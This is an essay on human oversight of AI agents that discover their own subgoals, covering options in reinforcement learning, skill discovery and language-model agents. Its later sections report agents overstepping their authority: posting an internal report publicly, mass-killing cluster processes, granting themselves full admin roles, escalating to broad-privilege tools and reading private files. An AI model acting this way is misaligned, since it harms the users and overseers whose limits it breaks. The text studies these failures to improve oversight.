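# At what level of abstraction should humans oversee agents that invent their own subgoals?

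## Plans, skills and actions: the levels at which an agent can be overseen

An AI agent pursues a goal by splitting a task into parts, calling software tools or moving motors, observing the result and choosing its next action, often with nobody watching. Human oversight means that a person can check this behaviour and correct or stop it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act makes such oversight a central safeguard for high-risk AI systems, but the usual models of oversight are based on machines that present a person with identifiable decisions. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) write in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that an agent instead generates a stream of small actions, each perhaps of little consequence, whose combined effect can be severe. A person who reviewed all of them would lose the benefit of delegating the work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI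 Safety Research Priorities* (2026) goes further and calls it impossible for humans to approve each action in a long chain. Overseers therefore have to decide how detailed a description of the agent's behaviour to review.

Suppose a company tells an office agent to cut its monthly cloud bill (for rented computers and storage) by 20%. The agent writes a plan with 6 steps: list what the company pays for, shut down idle servers, shrink oversized ones, move old files to cheaper storage, sign a discount contract for the remaining machines, and check the new bill. To carry out the plan, it makes 30 skill calls, which issue 600 commands in total. Twelve of those commands are irreversible, such as deleting a disk.

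A person can describe this behaviour at four levels. The plan is an ordered list of subgoals or skills that the agent states before carrying them out, where a subgoal is an intermediate result it pursues on the way to completing its task. A skill is a reusable behaviour made up of many small acts, here an average of 20 commands per call. A primitive action is the smallest act the system can take or log, here a single command. The outcome, for the company, is next month's invoice and whether everything still works.

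### The option, a formal account of a skill

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from trial and reward, has exact terms for most of this. A state is the situation at a given moment, which here includes which servers are running, what each costs and who is using them. In each state the agent takes an action, and the environment responds with a new state and a reward, a number that might here be the money saved minus a penalty for outages. A policy, π, gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent tries to find the policy with the highest expected sum of future rewards, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Researchers call this set-up a Markov decision process, or MDP. In a basic MDP the agent chooses one action at a time, and there is no way to represent a course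 of action that lasts several steps.

*Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) defines an option as a triple (I, π, β). The start set I contains the states in which the agent may begin the option. The internal policy π selects actions while the option runs. The stopping probability β gives, for each state, the chance that the option ends when the agent arrives there. The paper's example is an option for opening a door. The agent can begin it only where there is a door, the policy has the agent reach for, grasp and turn the knob, and the option ends when the agent recognises that the door is open.

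The cloud-bill agent might have an option called retire-idle-server. Its start set I contains the states in which some server outside the production system has had almost no traffic for two weeks and the agent has permission to delete it. The option is therefore unavailable for production servers. If the disk has no recent backup, the internal policy π makes one. If a backup exists and the server is running, π stops the server. If the server has been off for a while and no alarm has sounded, π deletes the disk, which is the irreversible command, and releases the network address. The stopping probability β is 0 while the server still exists and nothing has gone wrong. It is 1 once the server is no longer on the list of billed items, or if the backup fails or an alarm sounds.

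A rule such as "give up after 40 commands" does not fit this strict version, because the current state does not record how long the option has been running. Sutton and colleagues allow such rules in semi-Markov options, whose choices may depend on everything that has happened since the option began.

A second policy, µ, called the policy over options, chooses among the options. *Bayesian Nonparametrics for Offline Skill Discovery* (Villecroze, Braviner and colleagues, 2022) describes the process as a loop. First µ draws an option, then the option's internal policy draws an action, and the environment returns the next state. Whether the option then ends is random, with a stopping probability that depends on that state. If it ends, µ draws again; if not, the same option picks the next action. In the cloud-bill case, µ chooses 30 times while the internal policies choose 600 times. Treating a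 long stretch of behaviour as a single choice is called temporal abstraction. A primitive action counts as an option that always lasts one step, so µ can mix single commands with long skills.

Sutton and colleagues showed the benefits and limits of the abstraction in a grid of four rooms joined by hallways. An agent could move one cell up, down, left or right. The researchers added eight options, each of which led from anywhere in a room to one of its two hallways. They then ran a planning method that works out the value of every cell by spreading information outwards from the goal. After two rounds with single moves, most cells still had their starting value of zero, whereas two rounds with the hallway options were enough to value every cell accurately. But when the researchers put the goal in the middle of a room, the agent could not reach it with the hallway options alone and needed single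 moves as well. Large units save work but cannot express everything, both for a planner and for a person reading an agent's behaviour.

The same framework lets one treat an option as an indivisible unit when choosing it and still examine or change the policy inside. Sutton and colleagues also prove that an agent does no worse if it checks at each step whether switching to another option would be worth more than continuing, and switches when it would. An overseer who has let a skill begin can likewise keep the right to halt it midway.

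The other result is that the right action in a state can depend on which option is running. An agent that is picking up an object and one that is putting it down may act differently in the same situation. Someone who sees only the current state and a command to stop a server cannot tell whether the command is the first half of a deletion or a harmless part of resizing the machine.

### The level of description and the moment of oversight

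The choice of when to oversee an agent is separate from the choice of how detailed a description to read. Before execution, an overseer can approve or reject a plan, skill or action. During execution, a person or program can monitor the behaviour and flag or stop it. Afterwards, a reviewer can read the trace, the ordered record of what the agent did. Feedback in training instead shapes how the agent will tend to act on later tasks. Developers call this feedback process supervision when it covers the steps the agent takes, and outcome supervision when it covers only the final result.

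Each level can go with each moment. For the cloud-bill agent the sixteen combinations might look like this:

| Level | Approval before | Monitoring during | Review after | Feedback in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | A manager accepts the 6 steps | A program flags any new step | An auditor compares the work with the plan | Raters score proposed plans |
| Skill | An engineer clears retire-idle-server for use | A program flags a call that runs too long | An engineer reads a log of 30 calls | Raters score each finished call |
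| Action | A user confirms a command | A filter blocks a forbidden command | An engineer reads 600 lines of trace | Raters score each command |
| Outcome | The company fixes the 20% target and rules out outages | Staff watch spending and alarms | Accounts staff check the next invoice | The agent earns reward for the final saving only |

Published lists of oversight methods mostly group them by when they happen and don't specify a level of abstraction. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who use coding agents and found at least four forms of oversight work: setting controls before the first prompt, planning with the agent, monitoring in real time, and reviewing afterwards. Baum and colleagues start from an older list of a supervisor's activities by Thomas Sheridan, who studied people in charge of automated machinery.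 They place planning the task and teaching it to the machine before an agent's run, monitoring and intervening during it, and learning for next time after it. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the software that surrounds language models, lists approval before execution, review after it, and triggers that halt the agent when a risk signal appears.

These lists are useful, but "approval before execution" covers both one signature on a 6-step plan and 600 separate confirmations, which differ enormously in workload and expose different errors. Zhu and Cai (2026) observe in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a low-level argument error, while an operator who sees every tool call may miss the consequential one among hundreds. "Retire idle servers" looks reasonable in a plan even if the agent later passes the wrong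 server's number to the delete command. A person who confirms all 600 commands sees that number, but on average only one command in 50 is irreversible, and the person has to stay attentive through the other 49.

In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 agent products, 15 of which ask the user for approval at run time. They recorded separately what the user approves, at what granularity, and what event causes the agent to pause. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks by default about individual commands. Devin, Cognition's coding agent, asks the user to decide on the plan and later on the finished code change. GitHub's Copilot CLI can accept a standing permission, a single approval that covers all later actions of a kind for the whole session.

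The distinction also holds for review after the fact. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* examined customers' agents through single tool calls, which covered thousands of deployments but left no way to reconstruct how the calls combined into longer sequences. For its own Claude Code, the company could link requests and follow entire workflows, so only that review could have revealed a problem that lies in the sequence.

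### Hierarchies that people write and hierarchies that agents discover

The discussion so far assumes that somebody knows what the skills are. In the four-rooms experiment, the researchers built the hallway options by hand. When they later let an agent learn the policies inside its options, they still supplied the subgoals and left open where subgoals come from in general. An agent that discovers its own hierarchy finds its own subgoals, for instance by searching recorded behaviour for sequences that recur.

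In *Learning Options from Demonstration using Skill Segmentation*, Cockcroft, Mawjee and colleagues (2020) tried this in the same four rooms. They generated 5,000 journeys between random points and ran an algorithm that cut the journeys into segments and grouped similar segments, producing four skills. They then fitted one boundary around the places where each skill's segments began and another around the places where they ended. The resulting options resembled the handmade ones and sped up learning about as much, apart from a slower first few episodes. However, the discovered options could typically begin only on the path between hallways, whereas a handmade option could begin anywhere in its room.

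Even in this easy case, a small grid that anyone can take in at a glance, people had to work out afterwards what the agent had learned. When an agent discovers its own hierarchy, people lose an agreed name for each part, a known stopping point and a known range of effects.

When an agent invents its own skills, the first thing lost is an agreed name for each one. Villecroze and colleagues treat the options behind a set of recorded behaviour as latent variables, hidden quantities that an algorithm has to infer, and say that in a complex environment nobody can realistically know even their number in advance. The algorithm produces a set of unlabelled policies. A person may watch one at work and call it "retire idle server", but the label is a guess from the cases that person happened to see. For a similar reason, *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of skills in language-model agents,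 adds a callable interface to the triple as a fourth component, with a name, a list of parameters and a type of result. Options in reinforcement learning lack this interface because the higher policy selects them implicitly. A language model can name a skill it has made, but nobody else has agreed on what the name covers.

When an agent discovers its own skills, their stopping points become approximate. A handmade hallway option always ended as soon as the agent left the room. Cockcroft and colleagues instead inferred stopping regions from examples, after discarding journeys with rare endings. Their setting allowed up to a tenth of the remaining examples to fall on the wrong side of the boundary. In their grid, the error was at most a step or so from the hallway area. Imprecision can matter more where an agent learns β as a probability. Suppose a discovered skill has a 5% chance of stopping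 after every command. It runs for 20 commands on average, just like the skills in the cloud-bill example, but nearly one run in twenty goes past 60. In *Skill-Pro* (2026), a method by which language-model agents learn skills from experience, the stopping condition is a passage of ordinary language that the system evaluates against the current state, so the end of a skill depends on how the system interprets it. Villecroze and colleagues drop start sets altogether by letting every option begin in any state, which they describe as a common assumption.

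The range of effects is the hardest of the three to recover. When people write a skill for a planning system, they usually state its preconditions and effects. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026), a dissertation on robots, gives the example of picking up a book. Beforehand, the book must be on the table and near the robot, and the robot's hand must be empty. Afterwards, the robot holds the book, and the book is no longer on the table. Whoever wrote retire-idle-server could produce a similar list, covering one server, its disk, its address and one backup. Quartey judges that learned skills give only weak guarantees about what will happen and why. Even an overseer who knows that a skill has stopped may not know whether it succeeded, ran out of time or failed. An agent that discovered a money-saving skill by trial and reward might have learned to delete old backups along with idle servers,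 because backups cost money too, and there would be no list of intended effects to check it against.

Some systems lie between the two cases. Sutton and colleagues also had an agent learn the hallway options from random moves, given only a value of 1 for reaching the target hallway and 0 for leaving the room any other way. Because people had chosen the subgoal, each option still had a name and a known stopping point. But the agent learned its own route, which determined what it might disturb on the way.

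## How reinforcement learning agents discover skills without being told what to learn

In the four rooms, people chose the agent's subgoals. When nobody chooses them, the agent needs another standard for which skills are worth having. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), a survey of the field, defines option discovery as the problem of constructing the whole set of options. There are too many possible sets to try them all, so researchers give the agent an objective that narrows the search. It might learn options that increase its reward on the task, skills that differ from one another, or skills that account for the recorded behaviour of other agents. The resulting skills fit the objective, but people may not recognise or want them.

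### Options learned from the task's reward

*The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) derives a way to learn options from the task's reward alone. A person sets only the number of options. Every option can begin in any state, and at first they all act more or less at random. A part of the system called the critic estimates values from experience. Q(s, o) is the discounted reward the agent can expect from state s if it continues with option o, and V(s) is what it can expect if it chooses again among the options. The actor uses these estimates to adjust the options by gradient ascent, which changes each adjustable number (a parameter) slightly in the direction that raises the expected reward.

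The actor makes one adjustment to the policy inside the option:

θ ← θ + α · ∂log π(a | s, o)/∂θ · Q(s, o, a)

Here θ stands for the policy's parameters, α for the size of the adjustment, and Q(s, o, a) for the expected reward after taking action a while option o is running. Actions that lead to more reward become more likely. The reward comes from the whole task, so the option has no goal of its own.

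The actor also adjusts ν, the parameters of the stopping probability β:

ν ← ν − α · ∂β(s′, o)/∂ν · (Q(s′, o) − V(s′))

The difference in brackets, called the advantage, is the value of continuing the option minus the value of choosing again. If continuing in state s′ is worth 0.6 and choosing again is worth 0.8, the advantage is −0.2. The two minus signs cancel, and the option becomes more likely to stop there. If continuing is worth more, the option becomes less likely to stop.

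The method can produce options that make sense to people. When Bacon and colleagues tried it in the four rooms, the options learned to end mostly near the doorways, although nobody had marked these as subgoals. When they moved the goal after 1,000 episodes, the agent recovered faster than agents that used only single moves. In the Atari submarine game Seaquest, an agent with two options used one to go up and the other to go down.

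Often, though, the options degenerate, for example by shrinking to a single step. If the agent takes the best option whenever it chooses, V(s′) equals the value of that option. The advantage of any option is then zero or negative, so the update can raise the stopping probability but never lower it. Single actions are also enough to solve any MDP, so reward alone gives the agent no reason to keep a long skill. Bacon and colleagues expected their options to shrink over time for this reason, and they observed it in their experiments.

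To fix this, the researchers added a small constant, 0.01, to the advantage. If the current option is worth 0.800 and the best one 0.805, the constant raises the advantage from −0.005 to +0.005, so the option now tends to continue. The constant adds a preference for longer skills that came from the researchers rather than the task.

Options can also fail in the opposite way, when one of them takes over the whole task. *Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) attributes this to learning the options and the policy that selects them at the same time. Suppose one of four options happens to do slightly better early on. The agent selects it more often, so it improves, while the other three receive no reward signal to learn from and end up doing nothing useful.

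Later experiments confirmed this problem in practice. Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, ran the option-critic with four options in a four-room grid. The agent learned near-optimal behaviour and consistently reached the goal, but they report that the method "rarely learns four distinct, useful options". Some options looked like random movement in most of the grid. Khetarpal, Klissarov and colleagues (2020), in *Options of Interest*, also found that option-critic options did not specialise by room and stopped everywhere.

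Khetarpal and colleagues got better options by restoring a version of the start set, which the option-critic had dropped. Their agent learns an interest function, which assigns each option a number in each state. That number makes the agent more or less likely to choose the option there. The options then specialised in different parts of the grid and mostly stopped at sensible places. Over 70 runs, the agent also reached the goal in about 100 fewer steps on average.

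An agent can do its task well even if its options don't divide the task in a meaningful way. If the cloud-bill agent had learned its skills this way, its log might contain, instead of 30 skill calls, one call covering all 600 commands or 600 calls covering one command each. The skill level would then give a supervisor no more information than the level above or below it.

People can instead define the skills themselves and leave the details to the machine. In *MaestroMotif*, Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues (2024) described five skills for the computer game NetHack in ordinary words, such as a "Merchant" that finds shopkeepers and trades with them. A language model turned the descriptions into rewards and wrote code for when each skill should start and stop. The skills kept the names the researchers gave them, but the agent did not discover them itself.

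### Skills learned without any reward

Other methods remove the task altogether. The agent first practises in an environment with no reward from outside, and people give it tasks only afterwards. In the method that Eysenbach and colleagues introduced, the agent draws a random skill code z at the start of each episode, say a number from 1 to 8, and keeps it until the end. Its policy depends on both the state and the code. The aim is for each code to lead to recognisably different states, which the researchers express as maximising the mutual information between states S and codes Z:

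I(S; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | S)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(Z) is an observer's uncertainty about which code the agent drew, and H(Z | S) is the uncertainty left after seeing the state. The difference is large when the observer can easily identify the skill from the state. The method also rewards the agent for acting as randomly as it can while keeping each skill recognisable, which makes the skills more distinct.

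The researchers replace the observer with a second network, the discriminator, which they train to predict the code from the state. It assigns a probability q(z | s) to the true code, and the agent's reward at each step is log q(z | s) − log p(z), where p(z) is the probability of drawing that code. With 8 equally likely codes, p(z) is 0.125. If the state contains no information about the code, q is also 0.125 and the reward is 0. If the discriminator assigns the true code a probability of 90%, the reward is ln(0.9/0.125), or about 1.97. If it assigns only 1%, the reward is about −2.53.

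This reward alone was enough for simulated robots to learn to run, hop and flip. A two-legged "half-cheetah" learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds and to fall over, and a one-legged hopper learned to dive. Falling over earns as much reward as running if the discriminator recognises it equally well. An agent that practised this way on a company's servers could score highly by learning to delete disks, because a missing disk is easy to recognise.

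Skills can be distinguishable but still almost identical. Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, point out that mutual information does not depend on how far apart two states are. If the discriminator can already tell two slightly different robot poses apart, the robot gains no further reward by moving elsewhere. Agents trained this way often learn simple, static behaviours that cover little of the environment.

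Park and colleagues therefore replaced mutual information with a quantity that depends on distance. They measure the distance between two states by the smallest number of steps that leads from one to the other. A network φ learns to place each state as a point in a small space, under the constraint that one step in the environment moves the point by at most 1. The skill code z is now a direction in that space. For a step from s to s′, the agent earns

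r = (φ(s′) − φ(s))ᵀz

The superscript T means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results. Over a whole episode, the intermediate positions cancel, so the rewards add up to (φ(s_T) − φ(s₀))ᵀz, where s₀ is the first state and s_T the last. The agent earns the most reward by travelling as far as possible in the direction of its code.

Suppose the cloud-bill agent practises with this reward, and one command moves its point from (2.0, 1.0) to (2.6, 1.8). The change is (0.6, 0.8), whose length is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1, the most that the constraint allows. The reward is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6 if the code is (1, 0), 0.8 if it is (0, 1), and −0.6 if it is (−1, 0). The formula uses only the code and the positions before and after, so it doesn't measure whether anyone wants the change. With the code (1, 0), shutting down an idle test server and deleting the only copy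 of the customer records both earn 0.6 if each moves the point by (0.6, 0.8).

The formula also doesn't account for whether the agent can undo the step. Deleting a disk takes one command, but restoring it may be impossible. Distance in φ's space is the same in both directions, so it can't exceed the shorter of the two journeys, which is one step here. Park and colleagues mention this as a limitation for environments where going back is much harder than going forward. It mattered little in their own tests, where robots could mostly walk back the way they came.

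In those tests, only this method learned to move a simulated four-legged robot and a humanoid around from camera images alone. The skills were then frozen, and a higher-level controller learned to choose among them for particular tasks. The task's reward is used only at that stage, so it affects which skill the agent uses but not what the skill does.

A person can direct such an agent to a target state g by calculating the code that points towards it, which is φ(g) − φ(s) scaled to length 1. Park and colleagues used this method to send their robots to chosen goals without further training. The person does not need a name for the skill that leads to the goal, but the goal does not specify the route.

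Both approaches are still in use. *Can a MISL Fly?* (2024) explained the distance-maximising method in terms of mutual information and presented a new mutual-information method that performs equally well. *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning* (2026) applies skill discovery to four-legged robots.

*Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL* (Park, Oh and colleagues, 2026) reports a weakness in the distance-maximising method that is more important for oversight. A robot given the same code followed different paths at different times during training. The paper calls this semantic drift. It happens because φ, which gives the code its meaning, keeps changing as the agent learns. The same codes also produced different paths when a robot that had always started from one spot in training started elsewhere, because the policy had come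 to depend on the robot's absolute position.

To correct for drift, the system relabels old experience. It works out the direction from the start of an earlier episode to its end under the current φ, then replaces the old code with the one for that direction. Another component makes the policy rely less on absolute position. Relabelling keeps the agent's training consistent, but a person's notes about the codes can still go out of date. An engineer who watched code 5 in the first week and wrote down "walks left" would have to check again after further training, and from several starting points.

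Some researchers use people's wishes to guide skill discovery. *COLLIE* (2026) lists methods that do this with safety constraints or human values, and *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026) uses human feedback.

### How a subgoal can work against the task

Even when an agent has a task, a sensible subgoal on the way to it can cause trouble. Sutton and colleagues show this in a grid with two rooms joined by a hallway. The agent starts in one room and receives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal in the other. Between the start and the hallway lies a grey field, where every step gives a reward of −1. The discount γ is 0.99. The hallway is a natural subgoal because every route to the goal passes through it.

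The best route goes round the field. It takes 12 steps to the hallway and 6 more to the goal, so the final reward is worth 0.99¹⁷, or about 0.84. For comparison, suppose that a direct route reaches the hallway in 8 steps, and that steps 3, 4 and 5 cross the field. The return for the whole task is then

0.99¹³ − (0.99² + 0.99³ + 0.99⁴) ≈ 0.88 − 2.91 = −2.03

To do the task well, the agent should go around the field. But a common way to train an option for a subgoal is to penalize the agent by 1 for every step until it reaches the subgoal, whatever else the step does. The direct route then has a smaller total penalty, so the agent learns to walk through the field.

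Sutton and colleagues propose reward-respecting subtasks instead. While the option runs, it earns the same rewards as in the main task, and it receives an extra bonus if it stops at the subgoal. The size of the bonus matters a great deal, as one can see by working out what each route would earn:

| What the agent maximises | Round the field (12 steps) | Through the field (8 steps) | Preferred route |
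|---|---|---|---|
| Return for the whole task | 0.84 | −2.03 | Round |
| Fewest steps to the hallway | −11.36 | −7.73 | Through |
| Task reward, with the hallway worth 1 | 0.90 | −1.98 | Round |
| Task reward, with the hallway worth 100 | 89.53 | 90.30 | Through |

When the hallway is worth 100, the agent gains more by arriving four steps earlier than it loses to the penalties. The researchers' experiments followed the same pattern. The learned option avoided the field at a value of 1, took the shortest path at 100, and behaved somewhere in between at 10.

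The bonus also helps to explain the option-critic's troubles. If stopping at a subgoal is worth no more than it is in the main task, the subtask is the same as the main task, and nothing makes one option different from another. A separate subgoal therefore has to draw the agent somewhat away from the main task, but if the bonus is too large, the agent neglects that task.

A bad option may do little harm if the agent can decline to use it. In the two-room grid, the planner still found the best route when it was given the shortest-path option, because it had an accurate model of the option's consequences and could use single moves instead. Planning was just slower than with single moves alone. But an overseer who reads "go to the hallway" in a plan has no such model, and the phrase could describe either the best route or the shortest one.

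Reward-respecting subtasks also protect only what the reward measures. In the cloud-bill case, an agent pursuing such a subtask would avoid causing outages but could delete old backups, because the reward doesn't penalize losing them. The method doesn't determine which subgoals to pursue either. The researchers chose the hallways for their experiments, and they describe the remaining problem of discovery as deciding which features of a state are worth seeking.

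### Subgoals inside a model that predicts actions

An algorithm can find subgoals in recorded behaviour without anyone listing them, because agents pursuing goals leave patterns in their actions. *Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery* (Harvey, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2026) extracts such patterns from unlabelled recordings of video games, including the full version of Minecraft. The method divides each recording into skills, then uses a kind of grammar to arrange them in a hierarchy, where larger skills consist of smaller ones as sentences consist of phrases.

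Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, looked inside a neural network instead. They used autoregressive models, which learn to predict the next item in a sequence from the items before it, as language models do with text. Their sequences recorded what an expert agent observed and did as it visited coloured squares in a set order. The data contained no rewards and no labels for where the agent was heading.

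In one environment, an agent moved around a 7-by-7 grid with eight coloured squares and four walls. In the other, a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", had to walk between four coloured areas by controlling the force on each of its eight joints. A subgoal in the grid was visiting a particular pair of colours in succession, and for the ant it was reaching a single colour.

The researchers first tested whether the grid model represented the subgoals. This kind of network passes a long list of numbers, the residual stream, from layer to layer, and each layer reads it and adds to it. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of these numbers for each possible subgoal and turns the sums into probabilities. The probe's accuracy rose from 30% in the early layers to about 50% around the middle, compared with 25% for guessing among four equally common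 subgoals. The probe also gave the correct subgoal a higher probability as the agent's movements gave more evidence of where it was going.

A probe shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test whether the model does, the researchers changed the residual stream while the model was running. For each subgoal, they trained a controller, a matrix U that alters the stream e by the rule e ← e + Ue. They then switched the controllers on by hand in the right order. With a high success rate, the model completed new combinations of subgoals that were longer than any in its training. The controllers worked best near the middle of the network.

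So far the researchers had supplied the subgoal labels. They next built a metacontroller, a second network that has to find the subgoals for itself. It works in four steps:

1. An encoder reads the residual stream and proposes a new code z̃ for what to do next.
2. A switching unit produces a number β between 0 and 1.
3. The system combines the proposal with the previous code: z_t = β · z̃_t + (1 − β) · z_{t−1}. If β is 0 it keeps the old code, and if β is 1 it adopts the new one.
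4. A decoder turns the code into a controller U, which changes the stream.

The researchers froze the original model and trained the metacontroller to improve its predictions of the expert's next action. The encoder had access to the whole recording, including what came later, but a penalty limited how much of that information the codes could carry. The researchers did not specify when the switching unit should switch, or even that it should switch rarely, but it learned to stay close to 0 most of the time and jump to about 1 when the expert moved on to a new subgoal. For the ant, the switches matched the true subgoals almost perfectly.

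Freezing the original model was essential. When both networks learned together, the system usually switched only once, at the beginning, which is the familiar failure in which one skill does everything.

The last step was to train the system on harder tasks by reinforcement learning. In the grid, the agent had to visit twelve squares in order, and it earned a reward of 1 only if it completed the sequence. Ordinary reinforcement learning randomly varies the model's individual moves and strengthens those that lead to reward. This succeeded about once in a million attempts, so there was almost nothing to strengthen.

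In a method called internal reinforcement learning, a new policy chooses the codes z while everything else stays fixed. The original model becomes part of the environment. Each code stays active until the switching unit triggers a switch to another, so the policy makes a few choices while the agent makes dozens of moves. The twelve squares amount to six subgoals. If each code led reliably to one of four subgoals, a random policy would find the right order about once in 4⁶, or 4,096, attempts.

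Internal reinforcement learning reached a high success rate in both environments. For the ant, the researchers measured success relative to the expert agents, which completed only about 70% of such tasks. Every other method they tried, including an earlier hierarchical method and a version of their own system that switched at every step, failed to learn within a million episodes. Kobayashi and colleagues caution that these were small, controlled environments built around subgoals, and they leave larger models such as language models to future work.

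The experiments matter to an overseer because they show that a subgoal can exist as a pattern of activations and steer behaviour for many steps without being expressed in words. The probe could label the pattern only because the researchers had designed the tasks and knew the true subgoal at every moment, and it could choose only from a fixed list of labels. If the cloud-bill agent had formed a subgoal of removing old backups, a probe trained to recognise "shut down servers" and "move files" would have no label for it and would spread its probabilities over the subgoals it was trained on.

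The switching unit may be more useful in such a case because it needs no labels. A monitoring program could pause the agent, or save a record of the state, whenever β jumps towards 1. A person would then know that the agent had started something new, but not what it was.

Researchers can also try to name a code by watching what the agent does when it is active. Kobayashi and colleagues let the ant act on random codes, noted which code was active when it reached a given colour, and later used that code in other situations. When they inserted a "go to blue" code partway through a run, the ant reached blue in 36% of cases, compared with 23% without it. In another test, they used a code to send the ant straight from one colour to a second, in an order that never occurred in its training, and its success rate rose from 10% to 24%. The codes therefore carried some of the meaning that the researchers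 had read into them, but a supervisor who approved "go to blue" because of its name would have seen the ant fail to reach blue in almost two runs out of three.

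## How language-model agents set subgoals and build up their own skills

Researchers had to decode the ant's subgoals from patterns of activation. An agent built on a language model usually writes its subgoals in words, because it plans by producing text. A supervisor can read a subgoal such as "move old files to cheaper storage" without training a probe. However, nobody has to approve the subgoals before the agent acts on them, and the agent can add, change or drop them while it works.

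### How an agent splits a task and revises the split

Many agents run on a loop known as ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting". The model reads the task and a record of what has happened so far, then writes some reasoning and one action, such as a command. The harness, the software around the model, carries out the action and adds the result to the record, and the loop repeats.

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four ways developers can build planning into this loop. With a predefined plan, the agent writes all the steps at the start and follows them without changes. With a sequential plan, it carries out one step, reads the result and revises the remaining steps. With a hierarchical plan, an orchestrator (an agent in charge) divides the task into subgoals, hands each one to a subagent and combines the results. With search,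 the agent writes several complete plans and tries them all, and a judge picks the best run.

Suppose the cloud-bill agent plans sequentially. It reaches step 4, moving old files to cheaper storage, and finds that this storage rejects very large files. It might replace the step with "compress the files, then move them" or "delete files that nobody has opened for two years". Both would bring the bill closer to the 20% target, but the company asked for neither.

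### Subgoals that no person wrote

The agent already sets its own subgoals in its first plan. The company asked only for a lower bill, and the agent decided to sign a discount contract, which might commit the company to a year of payments.

An orchestrator writes more subgoals when it briefs its subagents. It might tell one to "cut storage costs by 30%", a figure the company never mentioned, and leave out the company's rule against outages. A subagent that sees only the brief has no access to the rule, and its commands may not reveal the problem. *Same Action, Different Justification* compares pairs of runs that end in the same action, which the agent had authority to take in only one of them. Language models that judged the action from its tool, target and parameters scored near zero when the runs differed in what a delegating agent had been entitled to pass on.

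Agents also invent subgoals when something fails. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, measured this in 544 simulated scenarios. Each contained a user's request and six tools, any of which could do the job. Three tools had narrow powers and three had broad ones, such as administrator access. The researchers made the narrow tools fail with temporary errors, such as a lost connection, and counted how often an agent used a broad tool before it had tried all the narrow ones.

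Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. GPT-5.2 was among the more careful and stayed below 10%, but it chose broad tools more often after failures. It chose one straight away in only 5 scenarios, compared with 13 after one narrow tool had failed and 35 after two had failed. A person might also try a broader tool after two failures, and the agent couldn't be sure that a third narrow tool would work. But the errors had nothing to do with permissions, so they gave the agent little reason to think that a more powerful tool would help.

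Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes three incidents inside the company, all of which an automated check stopped:

- Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive. When the upload failed, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead.
- During a long session, Claude tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods, which are small groups of programs running on a cluster. It also queued deletions that would have shut down hundreds of processors in the middle of training jobs.
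- A user asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing. Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account.

The public posting is the clearest case of a fallback subgoal. The user presumably wanted the report where colleagues could read it, and a public website meets that description. The agent kept the part of the goal it could still achieve but lost the unstated condition that the report should stay inside the company. In the billing case, the agent took a far broader action than the task required, even though nothing had failed. Anthropic does not explain what led to the mass kill.

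### How often agents exceed their authority

Three incidents can't show how common such behaviour is. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests for it more systematically. The researchers collected 44 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions and turned them into 286 tasks in ten fields, including travel, finance and software.

Each task had a contract that gave the user's instruction, the criteria for completing it, and a list of actions outside the agent's authority. A run exceeded authority if the agent took any listed action, whether or not it did damage. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The run counts as both a success and a breach because the agent finds the right fix but also posts sensitive code in a reply from the user's account.

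The test environment did not block the forbidden actions, and the agent could always complete the task without them. The agent could also contact a simulated user, who refused any forbidden action the agent proposed but never gave a warning unprompted.

The researchers ran every task with four models, two levels of reasoning effort and three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of them. The rate ranged from 10.5% for the best combination of model, effort and harness to 26.6% for the worst. More reasoning made almost no difference overall (19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort). Agents exceeded their authority about as often in the runs where they completed the task (19.1%) as they did overall.

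In some breaches, an agent invents one subgoal after another. In one case, a user asked Gemini 3.8 Flash for this quarter's target figure, which was in the agent's workspace. The agent listed the running processes, searched the home directory outside its workspace and read a private finance file before it ran out of steps. Other breaches happen because the agent misreads the instruction.

Each task put pressure on the agent. The instruction might not specify where to stop, for example, or the permitted route might take more steps than a forbidden shortcut. Some tasks contained malicious instructions planted by a third party. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents exceeded their authority more often under ordinary pressure (23.5%) than under attack (17.6%).

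Agents that consulted the user before finishing had a lower breach rate, 14.0% compared with 21.6% for the rest. This doesn't prove that asking prevents breaches, because the agents decided for themselves when to ask. In 313 of the runs with a breach, the agent contacted the user, but in 214 of these it did so only after the first forbidden action.

Zhang and colleagues built their tasks from known failures and added pressure to each, so it is too strong to conclude, as they do, that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authorisation in one. But they counted only the actions on their lists and stopped every run after about five minutes or 35 turns, so they would have missed other breaches and any that develop over days.

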